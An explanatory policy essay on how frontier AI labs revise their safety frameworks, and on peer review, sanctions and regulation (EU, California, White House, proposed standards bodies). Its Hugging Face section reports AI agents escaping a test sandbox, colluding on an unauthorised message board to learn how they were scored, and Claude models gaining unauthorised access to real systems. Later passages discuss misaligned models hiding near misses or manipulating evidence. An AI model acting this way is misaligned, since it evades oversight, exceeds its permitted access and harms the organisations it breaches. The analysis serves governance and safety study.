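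GovAI reacted badly at first but became more positive on a closer reading. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which would put it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

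The case against the rewrite is that a promise to pause can be useful even if the company might break it. Breaking it in public would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Because pausing is so expensive, keeping the promise would have been a credible signal of danger. If a company instead admits to a high risk in a report and then justifies the release, it will not cause the same alarm. GovAI accepts this point. It also notes that many people had taken the promise as binding, that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some now trust Anthropic's other commitments less. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may drop their own promises to pause without copying the new reports. If the problem is that labs cannot act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

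The rewrite fails the test of notice because Anthropic published it on the day it took effect, as its own rules allow. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, but the rewrite removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on this risk for its strongest models without waiting to cross the threshold, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 that same day.

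Anthropic supported its rewrite with more argument than evidence, and conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't explain why it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks. The change log covers the whole rewrite in two sentences and a link. No outsider had to agree to the rewrite. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Readers objected afterwards, which led to the corrections in version 3.1.

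In place of the pause, Anthropic offered the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, many with dates. The Roadmap seems to have had some effect. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. But Anthropic sets these goals and judges the results, and missing one does not stop a release. The replacement therefore gives the public more information about the risk but does less to limit it, so the rewrite weakens the framework on the fifth test, even if GovAI is right that it was the best option available.

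### Moving a threshold while approaching it

Anthropic has since redefined its remaining threshold for automated AI research twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It was also met if Anthropic observed or expected progress at double the normal rate, automation was a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend looked likely to accelerate further.

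Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, a lab makes two normal years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That is a real reason, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the change makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic made it one week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the models covered in its next Risk Report.

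*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A suspicious reader would have expected Anthropic to avoid declaring this, so the declaration gives some support to its claim that milder consequences lead to more honest assessments. It also supports the critics, because the main consequences are now security projects, closer monitoring and more reports. Zinner found no separate announcement outside the amended prospectus, and outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision.

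Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had earlier removed its promise to pause releases. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws that would slow the frontier down. The pause shows that a lab may act cautiously without a written commitment, but Anthropic's policy sets no condition for ending it. If Anthropic resumes releases, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did so because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor had released something better.

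The May revision of the threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help a team make a chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It now asks whether the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose skills such a team would need, for a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less harm but seems to require more ability. In its log, Anthropic says only that the new threshold better tracks the threat it is concerned about. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model below the new threshold, with some uncertainty. It would be useful to know whether the model would have crossed the old one. A lab could easily answer such questions by judging each new model against both versions for a few months after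 a change.

Another change in July reduced a check inside the company. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 people. It said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in such a fast-growing company. In exchange, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version, which its earlier report already did. Two hundred readers is still a lot, so this looks more like a reasonable adjustment than an attempt to hide something.

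### One revision each by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped covering persuasion in the framework and relied instead on usage rules and investigations of misuse. These are not equivalent to the earlier approach because they apply only once people are using a model, whereas under the old framework OpenAI assessed a model's persuasive abilities before release.

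OpenAI did publish a list of changes. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list omitted a cut in the testing of fine-tuned models, versions a developer has trained further. A change log that omits a loosened rule is in one respect worse than no log, because readers who trust it will stop looking for other changes. OpenAI also gave almost no notice. The day after publishing the framework, it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had assessed under the new rules.

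Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added to its safety framework. It added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous before any customer had access to it. A lab hardly needs to defend adding a risk, but SaferAI scored the new version lower on several criteria, so the framework had become broader and, in places, weaker. Google DeepMind's announcement focused on the improvements. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and adds the "tracked capability level". This looks like a tightening, provided that reaching the new level requires the company to act.

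### Clauses about competitors

Several labs have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do not have similar ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, the second version broadened the clause to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the American government to act.

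Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards that it might lower if others were weaker. It now begins with more modest ones and promises stronger ones in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. The commitments are therefore weakest in the conditions that Anthropic says it fears, because a close race rules out the first situation and a single careless competitor rules out the second.

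OpenAI's 2025 framework sets stricter conditions for lowering its own safeguards when another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was less specific in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

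### How comparison can lower standards

Suppose Lab A's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse its model and Lab B's block 80%, and each lab faces 1,000 attempts. Comparing the two could lead to quite different results.

| What the labs do | Lab A blocks | Lab B blocks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 80% | 250 |
| Lab B copies Lab A | 95% | 95% | 100 |
| Lab A relaxes to just above Lab B | 81% | 80% | 390 |
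| Lab B relaxes too, and Lab A follows | 76% | 75% | 490 |

In the last two rows, Lab A stays more protective than its rival. Lab B can defend its cut by pointing to marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to what other models already make possible. That risk looks smaller now that Lab A has relaxed. Each lab can therefore justify each step by pointing to the other, while the number of successful attacks nearly doubles. OpenAI's condition that a change must not add to the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a change meets the condition.

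Lab A's stricter safeguards matter for the future even if they prevent nothing now. If attackers can switch freely between models, all 2,000 attempts will go to Lab B, and 400 will succeed whatever Lab A does. This is a serious argument for letting Lab A relax, since its stricter safeguards also annoy its customers. But if Lab B later improves to blocking 95% of attempts and Lab A still blocks 95%, only 100 will succeed. If Lab A has dropped to 81%, the attackers will move to Lab A and 380 will succeed, so Lab B gains little by improving.

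Peer review is safer if labs use it only to raise standards. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, when this costs no more, can only raise Anthropic's standards. Amodei believes that competition for staff has a similar effect. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see. It would not help much with the quality of a classifier or a monitoring system, which candidates can't see. For those, the labs would need a fixed minimum standard that doesn't depend on what competitors do.

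### Whether review can keep up

In April 2026 a model beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberate way in, and a typical run with the newer model cost only $168. The reviews that might have responded to this change have much longer cycles.

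| Review | Usual interval | Rounds between April and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Three to six months | One |
| A lab's assessment of its own framework under the EU's code of practice | One year | One at most |
| WANO's peer reviews of nuclear plants | Four years, with a follow-up after two | None at most plants |

WANO can wait four years between reviews because nuclear plants change slowly. The interval for AI has to be shorter, and outside review adds its own delay. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, and it runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of one part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They based it only on the report itself and called it relatively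 lightweight. METR published its more detailed review of the part on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the cutoff date for the report's coverage of Anthropic's models. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and five days later it declared that it had met the threshold under discussion.

More frequent reviews are only part of the answer, because labs need time to improve their tests, as Anthropic found in 2024. It would help more to have events trigger reviews instead of fixed dates. Anthropic's policy already does this to some extent. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. Zinner notes that in November the company told investors it had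 previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it happened.

Labs can share news of an incident without waiting for a full review. Like INPO, the EU's code of practice sets a short deadline for urgent cases, giving labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. A workable system for AI could combine such deadlines with a review of the whole framework, perhaps once a year. If an urgent report showed that a threshold was wrong, the lab could tighten it immediately and leave careful redrafting for the next full review.

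### What labs learned from the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave AI labs a chance to learn from a smaller failure before a disaster, as Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen want oil firms to do. OpenAI's models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

METR's August investigation, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. The finding gives labs a reason to review their thresholds as well as their test environments, because a threshold for what one model can do is a poor guide to what 700 cooperating agents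 can do.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three similar cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old records, and it urged other labs to do the same. This is very close to the learning that Sabel and colleagues describe, and it happened without a formal system of peer review.

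But Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, missed a case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting records METR had requested, Anthropic came across a set that the search had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic could have discovered the mistake six months before the Hugging Face break-in if it had been looking for this kind of near miss. Outside review can also help before the reviewer writes anything, because the lab has to go through its own records first, as Anthropic did for METR.

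OpenAI appears to be the only leading lab that began rewriting its framework after the break-in. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2026 versions both date from April. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as the reason in its September system card. But it had last revised its policy on 8 July, and when Zinner looked in November, the latest entry on the policy's web page was the August report. Counting only new framework versions would therefore miss most of what Anthropic had learned.

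A revision of Anthropic's policy might still have been justified, since a lab can weaken a framework by leaving it alone as well as by changing it. The February rewrite removed the references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the August report still leaves cyber risks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks Anthropic needs to address them in practice. After four break-ins by its own models, Anthropic has at least as much evidence for putting cyber risks back as it had for taking them out.

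### Harm that nobody can undo

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, and learning helps most when they can also repair the damage. Hugging Face could repair its systems, but nobody can get back every copy of a stolen model or recall an engineered virus that has started to spread. In such cases, if labs correct a rule only after the first failure, the correction may come too late.

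Near misses offer a partial way around this problem, because a catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose a system has three independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten. All three will fail together once in 1,000 cases, while exactly two will fail in 27. With a good reporting system, labs could learn a lot from those 27 near misses.

The safeguards on AI are unlikely to be so independent. If the same model writes a lab's code, reviews it and monitors the logs, one flaw in the model could make all three fail at once, and there might be no warning before a disaster. A misaligned model might also hide near misses. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems could eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

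Ordinary oversights can also last a long time. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, and the report will help it avoid another. But that lesson would not have helped the victims if someone had used the gap to make a weapon.

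Labs could therefore treat rules differently depending on whether the harm is reversible. They can safely experiment with how often to test for minor jailbreaks, or how to lay out a report, and correct their mistakes later. For stolen models, biological weapons and loss of control, the existing rule should stay in force until a replacement has passed all five tests. For these risks, doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold should also count against releasing it. This is compatible with experimentalist governance, because a provisional rule doesn't have to be easy to relax. But a rule that turns out to be needlessly strict will last longer. A lab that keeps such a rule could also fall behind competitors without one, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

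## What happens to labs that refuse to take part

Taking part in peer review can put a lab at a disadvantage, because a competitor that refuses avoids the cost and may win the lab's customers. Many economists therefore expect voluntary schemes to fail unless someone can punish companies that refuse to take part or only pretend to.

### Why voluntary review may need a threat

The argument has five steps:

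1. Taking part costs a lab money, some of its secrets and sometimes a delay before a release.
2. Much of the benefit goes to others, because a safer lab protects the reputation of the whole industry.
3. A lab can therefore gain by staying out, or by joining and doing little.
4. Embarrassment, useful advice and a sense of duty are too weak to prevent this.
5. So someone must be able to make refusal, and sham participation, cost more than real participation.

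*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the problems that arise because companies are tempted to do little. Some companies free-ride on the efforts of others. Companies with a lot to hide may join to look respectable (adverse selection), and members may slacken after joining if nobody can see what they do (moral hazard).

People disagree mainly about whether informal pressure is enough. Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, even though no one had threatened it. But news of an attack is directly useful to labs, whereas a finding that a lab should delay its next model mostly has downsides for that lab. The EU's Open Method had no penalties, and the governments that most needed pressure did the least.

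### Two kinds of threat

Private groups bargain in the "shadow of hierarchy" when an authority lets them settle a matter among themselves but can credibly impose its own rules if they fail. The idea comes from studies of bargaining between governments, employers and trade unions. The authority could write a tolerable rule alone, but the groups know more and could write a better one. They take part because they can estimate how much better off they would be under their own rule than under the imposed one.

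This threat achieves little if the authority is unlikely to act. Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, European associations of employers and workers have been able to negotiate agreements that the EU turns into binding law. As of 2007, Sabel and Zeitlin counted only six. In their view, the two sides reach such agreements only when the EU's legislators are ready to legislate and both sides expect to do better by negotiating.

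A penalty default is an outcome so unattractive that people cooperate to avoid it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in 1989 for certain rules that courts apply when a contract leaves something out. Suppose the rule is that a seller who breaks a contract pays only for losses it could have foreseen. A buyer who would suffer an unusually large loss from a late delivery then has a reason to tell the seller before signing. Most buyers and sellers might not have picked this rule, but it gets the better-informed party to share what it knows.

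Sabel and Zeitlin apply this to regulation. An authority threatens the participants with an outcome they all fear more than a compromise. To avoid it, they must set up a system for vouching for the information they give one another, and then act on what they know. The threatened outcome does not have to be a sensible way to run the industry, and Sabel and Zeitlin even think the threat is effective because the outcome would be so plainly unworkable. In the shadow of hierarchy, by contrast, the authority has a workable rule that it could impose.

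When talks stalled at the Florence Electricity Forum, which worked out rules for the EU's electricity market, the European Commission threatened to use its powers over competition, mergers and state aid. Those powers could hurt a stubborn company, but they could not produce a detailed system of charges for sending electricity across borders. Eberlein, the source for this account, was himself attracted to the idea that the forum worked in the shadow of hierarchy, meaning under the threat that government would impose its own rules. Threatening to punish companies and threatening to impose rules on them may therefore differ only in degree. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a government that doesn't know how to write a good safety framework can still stop a lab from releasing a model.

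### A lab that joins but ignores the findings

Suppose a lab joins a peer review but reports only the tests its safeguards passed. The reviewers still find a weakness in its monitoring system, which would cost $50 million to fix, including the delay, and the lab does nothing about it. If the lab cares only about money, it will fix the weakness when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds $50 million.

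| What happens if the lab is caught | Cost to the lab | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| The government imposes a workable monitoring rule | $100 million | More than 50% |
| The government blocks new releases until it is satisfied | $1 billion | More than 5% |

The imposed rule is an example of the shadow of hierarchy. It would probably solve the problem in the end, but the lab may gamble on refusing, since the rule would cost it only twice as much as cooperating. The block on releases is closer to a penalty default, and even a small chance of it is frightening. But a block would also hurt the government, which uses the models and wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. If the lab thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the government would follow through, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to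 deter it, as with the imposed rule. This is a weak point in Sabel and Zeitlin's argument, because the more damaging and unworkable the threatened outcome is, the harder it is to believe that anyone would impose it.

A penalty for refusing to join would not affect a lab that joins and then files false or selective reports or ignores findings. The penalty has to cover those violations too, as Sabel and Zeitlin's version does in principle, and someone has to detect them. Other labs would have trouble noticing that a report omits a test, but an assessor who works inside the lab might find the test in its records.

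### The chemical industry's scheme without penalties

The American chemical industry ran a large voluntary programme, Responsible Care, for years without punishing anyone. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines its effect on pollution. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

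All members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and methods. One code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

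King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each facility, they then calculated:

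relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size in that branch of the industry

Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, in a dirtier branch of the industry or had higher relative emissions. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities, so they are cautious about concluding that membership did harm. They are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but progress sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

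The study's models explain little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care also covered accidents and transport, where members might have done better. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, there is no sign that members outperformed other companies on the industry's most visible problem, although they had every opportunity to do so.

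Responsible Care is quite similar to the current system of safety frameworks, since each company sets its own targets and reports on itself. It was weaker than experimentalist peer review. Members met often to discuss problems, and leading companies could put pressure on laggards, but no company had to defend its results to an examiner from another company. The study therefore shows that goals, discretion and self-reporting may achieve little without checks or sanctions, but it doesn't show whether serious peer review without sanctions would do better. It also suggests that membership of a voluntary scheme is weak evidence of how safe an AI lab is, because the labs that most need a better reputation have the most to gain from joining.

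King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". These outsiders must know enough to judge a company and be independent enough to judge it fairly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO, which twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant. One of those assessments led to a shutdown. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made chemical companies publish their emissions, and AI labs publish nothing comparable about failed safeguards.

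The industry replied to the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, as quoted in Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance, and they include forums where members can negotiate new rules, which makes them close to an experimentalist system backed by a threat.

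### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU poses the strongest formal threat to frontier labs. Its AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, which includes writing a safety framework. A lab that refuses to sign the code must show that it complies in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

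Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. It could fine a lab with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million.

The code therefore operates in the shadow of hierarchy, with a mild penalty default. Labs that do not sign face no fine for refusing, but they lose a recognised way to comply and have to persuade the Commission that their own is good enough. This is sensible because it leaves room for a lab that has found a better method. However, it does not encourage peer review, because signing does not commit labs to examining one another. The Commission could encourage peer review by giving some weight to a lab's record in a credible one when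 judging compliance.

The threat also has limits. A lab can delay releasing a model in Europe, or not release it there at all. Because the Act focuses on models that companies put on the market, the Commission may also find it harder to deal with a model that a lab uses only internally.

### California and the problem of vague frameworks

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek fines from labs that break these rules or their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

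Fines for broken promises make a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose Lab A promises not to release a model that scores above 40% on a weapons test until two outside teams have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Lab B promises to take "appropriate measures" before releasing a model that might pose severe risks. Both then release equally dangerous models that score above 40%, with the same untested safeguards. Lab A has clearly violated its framework. Lab B can argue that its measures were appropriate, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise.

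SB 53 partly limits this problem. A framework must cover certain topics, such as thresholds and safeguards, and a lab may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it is hard to prove that a vague statement is false. A lab can also loosen a rule just before it would have broken it, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so bad publicity may well deter labs more.

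Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early, and it may be the most important one for peer review. If one lab has published a measurable threshold, officials can ask the others why they haven't, and they can hardly reply that it is impossible. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and predicts that California will need stronger assessment and incident reporting. Two of its authors have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in the law, one to Anthropic and the other to the state office that handles incident reports.

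### Promises and pressure in Washington

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review reports on the company's controls. An assessor could turn to that committee if the chief executive ignored a finding.

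The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked, so labs have little reason to expect that breaking the commitment would bring stricter rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the agreement was only "a start" but did not say what would follow if a company ignored it.

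Labs may have more to fear from the federal government than this suggests. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The threat of an unpredictable block could serve as a penalty default, since labs would give up a lot to avoid it. But a lab that opened its records to peer reviewers would apparently be as likely to have a model blocked as one that refused. The administration could change this by promising faster decisions to labs that had passed a credible review.

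Lawsuits are another threat. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. A large judgment could cost a lab far more than California's fines. But the risk of liability can also make labs less candid with reviewers, because anything they admit might later be used as evidence against them.

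### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further than the White House commitment. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar.

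The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

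By the end of September the founders had settled little else. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers remained undefined. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the founders had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open-source models, though the standards could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. The founders had discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for a leading position, but had not yet approached everyone on their list.

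Without a law behind it, the Standards Authority would lack the most important part of FINRA's design, which is compulsory membership. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A lab that left the Authority could keep selling its models. The Authority could still publish its findings or withhold a certificate, which would have some force if large customers or insurers insisted on certification. Otherwise it might resemble Responsible Care, but with better auditors. That would be an improvement, since King and Lenox considered the lack of outside checks a large part of Responsible Care's problem.

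Critics worry more about who would write the standards. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are. Cohere has its own interest in the matter, as it scored lowest of the twelve companies in SaferAI's comparison of frameworks. The objection is still a good one, because three founders could easily choose tests that suit their own products and that smaller developers cannot afford. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, which would add to the founders' influence. The founders could respond by giving smaller developers and outside experts seats on the committees that write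 the standards, and by publishing the reasons for each requirement.

### ARI's minimum standards

ARI's federal minimum standards would be mandatory for every company that spends at least $100 million a year on training and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Their safety frameworks would have to cover weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A standing group of government examiners, similar to the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, would study each lab's practices.

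The examiners would assess whether the lab follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check the first, but ARI would never delegate the second. This addresses California's problem, because a lab could no longer protect itself by writing a vague framework.

Parts of the plan are experimentalist. The federal regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, using examiners' findings from across the industry. If one lab proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every lab. Technical requirements could change as safety research advanced, as long as the public kept at least the same margin of safety. The plan also contains something like a penalty default. If a lab and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the lab would have to stop development or deployment until they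 resolved the dispute, which would give it a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly. No lab would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which should encourage candour.

The plan depends on a capable and fair regulator. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a lab's work for 72 hours, and longer if they asked a court for an extension. This power could prevent a disaster, but an administration could also use it against a company it disliked. Requiring evidence and judicial review reduces that danger. Examiners who spend years inside a few companies may also come to share the companies' views. ARI proposes rotating them, restricting moves between regulator and industry, and ending the system after nine years unless Congress renews it. ARI also admits that the government probably could not examine every lab continuously as the industry grew. The greatest obstacle is that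 Congress would have to pass the law, and the president opposes such legislation.

### Ball's certificates and liability protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, proposes rewarding labs that take part. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A lab could choose one and submit to an annual audit. In return, victims could not sue the lab for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The lab would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body found that the lab had broken the standards.

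Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate everyone a caller defrauds. He thinks judges and juries would otherwise write the first real standards for AI, case by case and without expertise. A lab that refused certification would remain exposed to such rulings. In Sabel and Zeitlin's terms, this unpredictable liability system would be the penalty default, and it has the advantage of already existing. The strength of the threat depends on how often victims could win such cases, which nobody knows yet.

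Competition between the private bodies would let them try different methods, but labs could also choose the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence. All its clients would then lose their protection, which would give careful labs a reason to avoid lax bodies. But with only about five leading labs, revoking a licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. A body with one or two large clients would also find it hard to be strict with them. Ball acknowledges that independence would be difficult because the bodies would need staff from the industry, and suggests limiting the number of such staff and their financial interests.

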